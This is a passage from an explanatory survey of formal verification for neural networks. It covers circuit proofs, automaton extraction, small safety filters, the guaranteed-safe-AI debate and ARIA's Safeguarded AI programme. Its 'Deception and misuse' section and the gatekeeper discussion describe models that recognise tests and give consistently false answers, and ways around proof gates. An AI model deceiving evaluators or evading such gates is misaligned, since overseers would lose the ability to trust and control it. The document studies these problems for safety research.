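A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. They usually check a circuit by running it on sample inputs and comparing its output with the network's. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a proof. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout an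 input region. To find a small circuit, their algorithm tries removing components one at a time and keeps each removal that passes this check.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the search took 2,971 seconds on average with proofs and 0.23 seconds with sampling. The proved circuits were slightly larger, with 19.2 components on average instead of 16.5. But only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region, and on TaxiNet, a network for steering taxiing aircraft, 9.5% did.

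Even if the circuit is tiny, the verifier has to bound the full network the circuit is compared with, once for every component the search tries to remove. These proofs therefore follow the same scaling curves as robustness proofs. The largest networks Hadad and colleagues used were small image classifiers.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, instead compared a circuit with a short program, which leaves the rest of the network out of the proof. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani first looked for an exact circuit in a trained model the size of GPT-2 small. The best sparse candidate was right on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. On a parallel task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, circuits were right on 247 and then 255 of 256 prompts. Only a circuit that used all 144 attention heads was right on all 512 prompts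 of the last test. Both tasks need the same algorithm, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so a task's simplicity does not predict the size of its circuit.

Somani therefore built a model that a solver could handle, in four steps.

1. Train a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax, and a piecewise-linear activation.
2. Remove all 25 layer normalisations by fine-tuning. The loss on web text was then 3.21, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary model trained in the same setting.
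3. Replace the selected attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to attend to from their identities and positions.
4. Freeze everything else and retrain only the weights that carry the chosen tokens' information through those heads.

The final circuit contains the token embedding, the first feed-forward layer, one programmed head and the output. Based on GPT-2 small's dimensions, the feed-forward layer and the head together have about 4.8 million weights, or 4% of the model's total.

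Somani proved four properties over 1,280 listed prompts. The circuit agrees with the reference program, irrelevant changes to the text do not alter its answer, small changes to the final vector do not alter it either, and each connection is needed for some prompt. The four proofs took 67 seconds in total. For a fixed prompt, the programs' choices and the state of every neuron are known, so the whole circuit reduces to exact fractions and the solver has nothing to search. The time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so at about 0.04 seconds each, 2.5 billion prompts would take three years on the same machine.

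The robustness result sounds stronger than it is. The changes, up to 0.01 per coordinate, apply to the vector that the last layer produces, and only one linear step remains after that. If u and v are the weight vectors that score the right and the wrong quotation mark, the answer is safe up to

ε = (lead of the right mark) / Σⱼ|uⱼ − vⱼ|.

The smallest such radius was 0.015. No bound had to pass through a layer, so the result can't be compared with robustness to changes in the prompt.

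The proof also covers the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. The full model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly too, but Somani established this by running the model. Before any heads were replaced, switching off the two selected heads had left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model already had another way to get the answer. Somani says that the proof doesn't show how the original model closes quotations, that it makes no claim about other prompts, and that bracket matching remains unverified at this scale. The solver found a counterexample on a short prompt outside the list.

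Some certificates do apply to GPT-2's original weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested whether groups of first-layer heads all keep their main attention target when every number encoding the prompt changes by up to ε. At ε = 0.001, one pair of heads passed on all 60 prompts and a group of three passed on 59. The two name-spotting heads described earlier never passed together at this ε. These bounds cover the heads' attention targets, not the model's output.

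### From a transformer to an automaton

A finite description of the model would let a verifier cover prompts of any length without listing them. Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and one matrix of weights Mₐ for each token a. Its value for the string abc is

ν · Mₐ · M_b · M_c · τ,

where ν and τ are vectors of starting and ending weights. Algorithms for comparing, combining and checking automata already exist, and some of them give answers that hold for strings of every length.

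Their first step rewrites one attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory. To compute attention at the last token, the memory only has to hold the running sum of the exponentiated scores and the running weighted average of the values. (The printed construction divides by the sum a second time at the end, an error that is easy to correct.) However, the scores depend on the last token's query, which isn't available while the network reads the earlier tokens. For a one-layer model, the network could keep a separate memory for each possible last token, but this doesn't work for a deeper model, where the query depends on the whole prompt.

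The second step finds the automaton's states from a Hankel matrix. Each row stands for a beginning of a string, each column for an ending, and each entry is the model's output on the two joined. For example, if the output halves with each token, the entry for a beginning of length i and an ending of length j is 2⁻ⁱ · 2⁻ʲ. Every row is then a multiple of every other, so the matrix has rank 1 and an automaton with one state reproduces the function. In general, the rank equals the smallest number of states needed. If the rank is too high, the method keeps only the largest components, and the resulting error is bounded for short strings.

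The matrix needs a row and a column for every string up to some length θ. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 1, it has 2.5 billion entries, and the method needs another matrix of that size for each token, about 500 TB in total at four bytes per entry. With θ = 2, filling the first matrix alone takes 6 × 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Agarwal and colleagues say they have not tried the method on a real transformer because it needs too much memory and computation. They suggest reducing these requirements with sampling and low-rank approximations, but it is not known whether a useful automaton for a large model would have a manageable number of states.

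### A small filter beside a large model

Developers can also put a small network next to the large one and verify only the small one. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP is built for this use, and Kaulen and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark for verifying language systems. One of its two classifiers recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. A chatbot could use the first to ensure it discloses that it is an AI, as recent EU legislation requires.

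Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifier receives 30 numbers, has 128 hidden ReLUs and produces two scores, which makes 4,226 parameters. The benchmark's designers took a sentence that should trigger the filter and generated variants by altering characters, altering words and rephrasing it with another language model. They embedded all the variants and used the smallest box containing them as the region to verify. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, which adds up to the contest's six-hour limit.

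The proof covers the points in the box, so it covers a new rewording only if Sentence-BERT places that rewording in the box. We can check this for a given sentence by running Sentence-BERT, but then we could also just run the classifier. The proof is useful for sentences that nobody has tried yet. Covering those requires bounding Sentence-BERT's output over all rewordings, which has all the difficulties described earlier because Sentence-BERT is itself a transformer.

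The size of the regions matters for the same reason. *NLP Verification* (2024), which introduced the approach behind safeNLP, also tested cubes that extend 0.005 in each direction from a single embedded sentence, a size chosen to make verification easy. A cube that small may contain no other sentence. A larger box is more likely to contain new rewordings, but it also contains more points that no sentence produces, and the proof fails if even one of them is misclassified.

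Erase-and-check avoids the problem by running the whole filter, including any encoder, but it covers only added tokens. Neither method constrains what the large model does with prompts that the filter lets through.

### Cost and scale by type of property

The table lists the largest model for which researchers have shown each type of property. It leaves out certificates with a stated chance of error and the next-token certificates for GPT-2, which rely on sampled estimates.

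| Property | What drives the cost | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Neurons to bound, cost of each pass, and splits needed when bounds are loose | VGGNet16, 138 million parameters; 2 billion for LipNeXt, which was designed for it |
| Behaviour on a finite domain | Number of inputs times the cost of one run | Somani's rebuilt GPT-2-sized model, on 1,280 prompts; larger models are feasible if the list is short |
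| Circuit behaviour | Size of the circuit, plus the full network if the proof compares the two | One quotation-mark circuit in the same rebuilt model; first-layer attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
| Filter behaviour | Size of the filter and number of inputs that vary | safeNLP classifiers, 4,226 parameters and 30 inputs, with the encoder unverified |

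## The dispute over proof as a route to safe frontier AI

Proofs about filters and circuits do not cover most of a frontier model's behaviour, and researchers draw different conclusions from that. Singh and Chawla, in *Position* (2025), want formal methods that prove safety properties of trained models and guide their training. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily and would instead prove properties of the code and machines that such models help design. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees that large models are out of reach, but he thinks proofs elsewhere solve less than their advocates claim.

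### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for such guarantees. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

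Most of the properties discussed so far relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Whether an output harms someone depends on what happens next, and a proof can't cover that without a description of the outside world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, is at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier tracks how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. If the guarantee covers only the system's output, nobody needs to understand the network that produced it.

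### Proofs that accompany an output

The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

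Suppose that a model designs the control rule for a water tank that holds 100 units. Between 0 and 10 units flow in each hour, and a pump can remove 15. The model proposes running the pump in every hour that starts with at least 80 units in the tank. It also supplies a certificate, the claim that no hour ever starts with more than 90. The checker has two cases to confirm:

- From a level below 80, one hour's inflow leaves less than 90.
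- From a level between 80 and 90, inflow and pump together leave at most 90 + 10 − 15 = 85.

A tank that starts at 90 or below therefore never overflows. The check takes the same few operations whether a small network or a trillion-parameter model wrote the rule, and it doesn't matter whether that model is honest.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* reports how often AI systems succeed at proving code correct. When a person supplies the code and the specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When a person writes only the specification and the AI must produce both code and proof, the rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny automates part of the proof, which may explain some of the difference. A failed attempt wastes computation, but a sound checker rejects it.

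Failed attempts at writing verified code also take relatively little compute. The dense trillion-parameter model from the runtime estimate would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 10,000 tokens of code and proof. A thousand attempts would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 65 million times fewer than bounding that model's hidden neurons for one prompt. A proof about the code establishes something different from a proof about the model, but only the proof about the code is computationally feasible today.

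The difficulty now grows with the size of the program instead of the size of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro say the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took people a "gargantuan effort". High success rates on benchmark tasks don't show how often AI would succeed on a program of that size.

### The specification objection

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. The tank's specification limits the water level but not where the pump sends the water, so a rule that floods a neighbour's cellar would pass the check.

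The problem is much worse for open-ended systems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

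Their main reply is that many useful specifications are much simpler. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A specification may also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For instance, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what counts as correct recognition of a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree.

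These replies work for devices and software, but they don't provide a specification for the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair point against rival methods, but it doesn't make harm easier to define.

### The world-model objection

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he writes, software could rarely get data about initial conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. In a passage reprinted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises the more remote worry that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes.

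Hatfield-Dodds illustrates the objection with an example from Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. He takes this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which he says would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposal replied in 2025 that they had meant only a proof that the machine would make no sequences except those on a biosafety board's list.

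The narrower version is feasible because the machine only has to compare a sequence with a list. The board makes the biological judgement, and the proof covers only whether the machine follows the list. But the original paper also described design software that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the general objection. They argue that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. No readable model predicts human behaviour well, so the world model can list a range of actions people might take, and the proof must hold for all of them. A system can also monitor its surroundings and switch to a backup if the world model appears to be wrong.

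A world model that allows for more possibilities covers more real events but makes safety harder to prove. If a storm brings 30 units of water in an hour, a tank at 79 rises to 109 and overflows, although the proof contains no mistake. The engineer could widen the world model to allow 30 units every hour, but then no rule would pass the check, because the pump removes only 15. A monitor would have to detect the storm before the water arrived, and the backup would need a larger pump.

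Uncertainty about the model also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved property holds in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The tank has 8,760 hourly steps in a year, so keeping this probability above 99% for that long requires ε below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one error in 870,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need about 300 years of records without an exception to show this at 95% confidence, unless physical reasoning could replace some of the data.

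Proponents' most ambitious reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI's weights, where nobody could audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats directly and examine each one. The dispute is about whether formalising the assumptions is worth the effort. It probably is for a tank, whose world model is one line long, but nobody has shown that the assumptions can be formalised for a system that talks to millions of people.

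### Deception and misuse

Robustness proofs do not address deception. A model that gives the same false answer to every rewording of a question is robust. Testing can also miss deception if, as noted earlier, the model recognises the test.

Proof-carrying outputs avoid part of this problem, since a deceptive model cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. The model can still choose any output that meets the specification, including harmful ones. Conversation has no specification, so a gate that required a proof for every output would block it, and a gate that exempted it would let it through unchecked.

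Misuse is a separate problem because someone can run a copy of the model without the gate. Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricting AI to answering questions would be unstable, because a user could turn the tool into an agent by asking in a loop which action is best and having each answer written as commands for a robot. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore place the gate in the hardware, where processors would run only code that has a proof of compliance. Laws would require every provider of powerful hardware to use these processors. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI depends on nearly universal adoption.

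Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that conventional software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Defenders reply that developers can keep the neural network and have it submit proofs with its answers. That works for tasks with a clear specification, but the rest need other safety work. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of methods that includes verification, so they disagree less in practice than his title suggests.

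### How Safeguarded AI has fared

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led until 2026. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

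ARIA first changed course in late 2025, when it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning skills needed for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he probably would not have selected any of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of those skills would soon arrive anyway. The money went to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

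The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper reduces risk much less if people can get similar capabilities without it. In the revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She now aims to make society more resilient by verifying critical software.

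The technical bet has therefore done better than the political one. AI improved at the needed skills so quickly that ARIA stopped paying to develop them, while the hope of routing powerful AI through a gatekeeper faded. Proofs are also easier to apply to cybersecurity, because engineers can describe a computer's behaviour far more completely than that of a body or a city. Hatfield-Dodds had already endorsed using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

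There is some precedent for success. In HACMS, a US defence research project, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Ammann points out that the effort needed for proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, and the programme aims to use AI to change this.

ARIA opened a rolling call in September 2026 for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group will attack each finished system. The results of those attacks will be better evidence than benchmark success rates. ARIA planned to notify the first applicants on 30 November 2026, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

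### What faster verifiers would settle

Suppose a verifier could decide any statement of the form ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)) about a trillion-parameter model within a second. Proving properties of trained models, as Singh and Chawla aim to do, would become practical. Hatfield-Dodds's first objection, that model weights are intractable, would no longer apply. Neither would his objection about rounding, if f were the function that the deployed hardware computes. Tegmark and Omohundro would lose their main reason for expecting that verified systems will generally not contain neural networks.

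Smaller advances in verification would also help Ammann's programme, which plans to cover power grids and other physical systems with neural controllers. Proofs about such systems often use a learned certificate in place of the tank's simple limit of 90, and checking the certificate can require bounding a neural network. These networks are still small, as the 275-parameter drone controller described earlier shows, so faster verifiers would let the programme attempt more.

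Someone would still have to choose X and ψ.

| Disagreement | Would faster verifiers settle it? | What else would it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone prove useful properties of a frontier model's weights? | Yes, if the bounds are also tight | Nothing for properties that people can already write down |
| Can verified systems contain neural networks? | Mostly | A way to specify each network's task |
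| Can verified software compete with machine learning? | In part | AI that writes large programs with proofs |
| What counts as harm? | No | Agreement among people, then a formal definition |
| Does the world model match reality? | No | Measurement, monitoring and backups |
| Will everyone use the gate? | No | Law, international agreement and secure hardware |

Deception falls between these cases. With the imagined verifier, a developer could list signs that a prompt is a test and prove that a model's answers don't change when a prompt contains one of them. The proof would not cover signs missing from the list or establish whether the answers were true.
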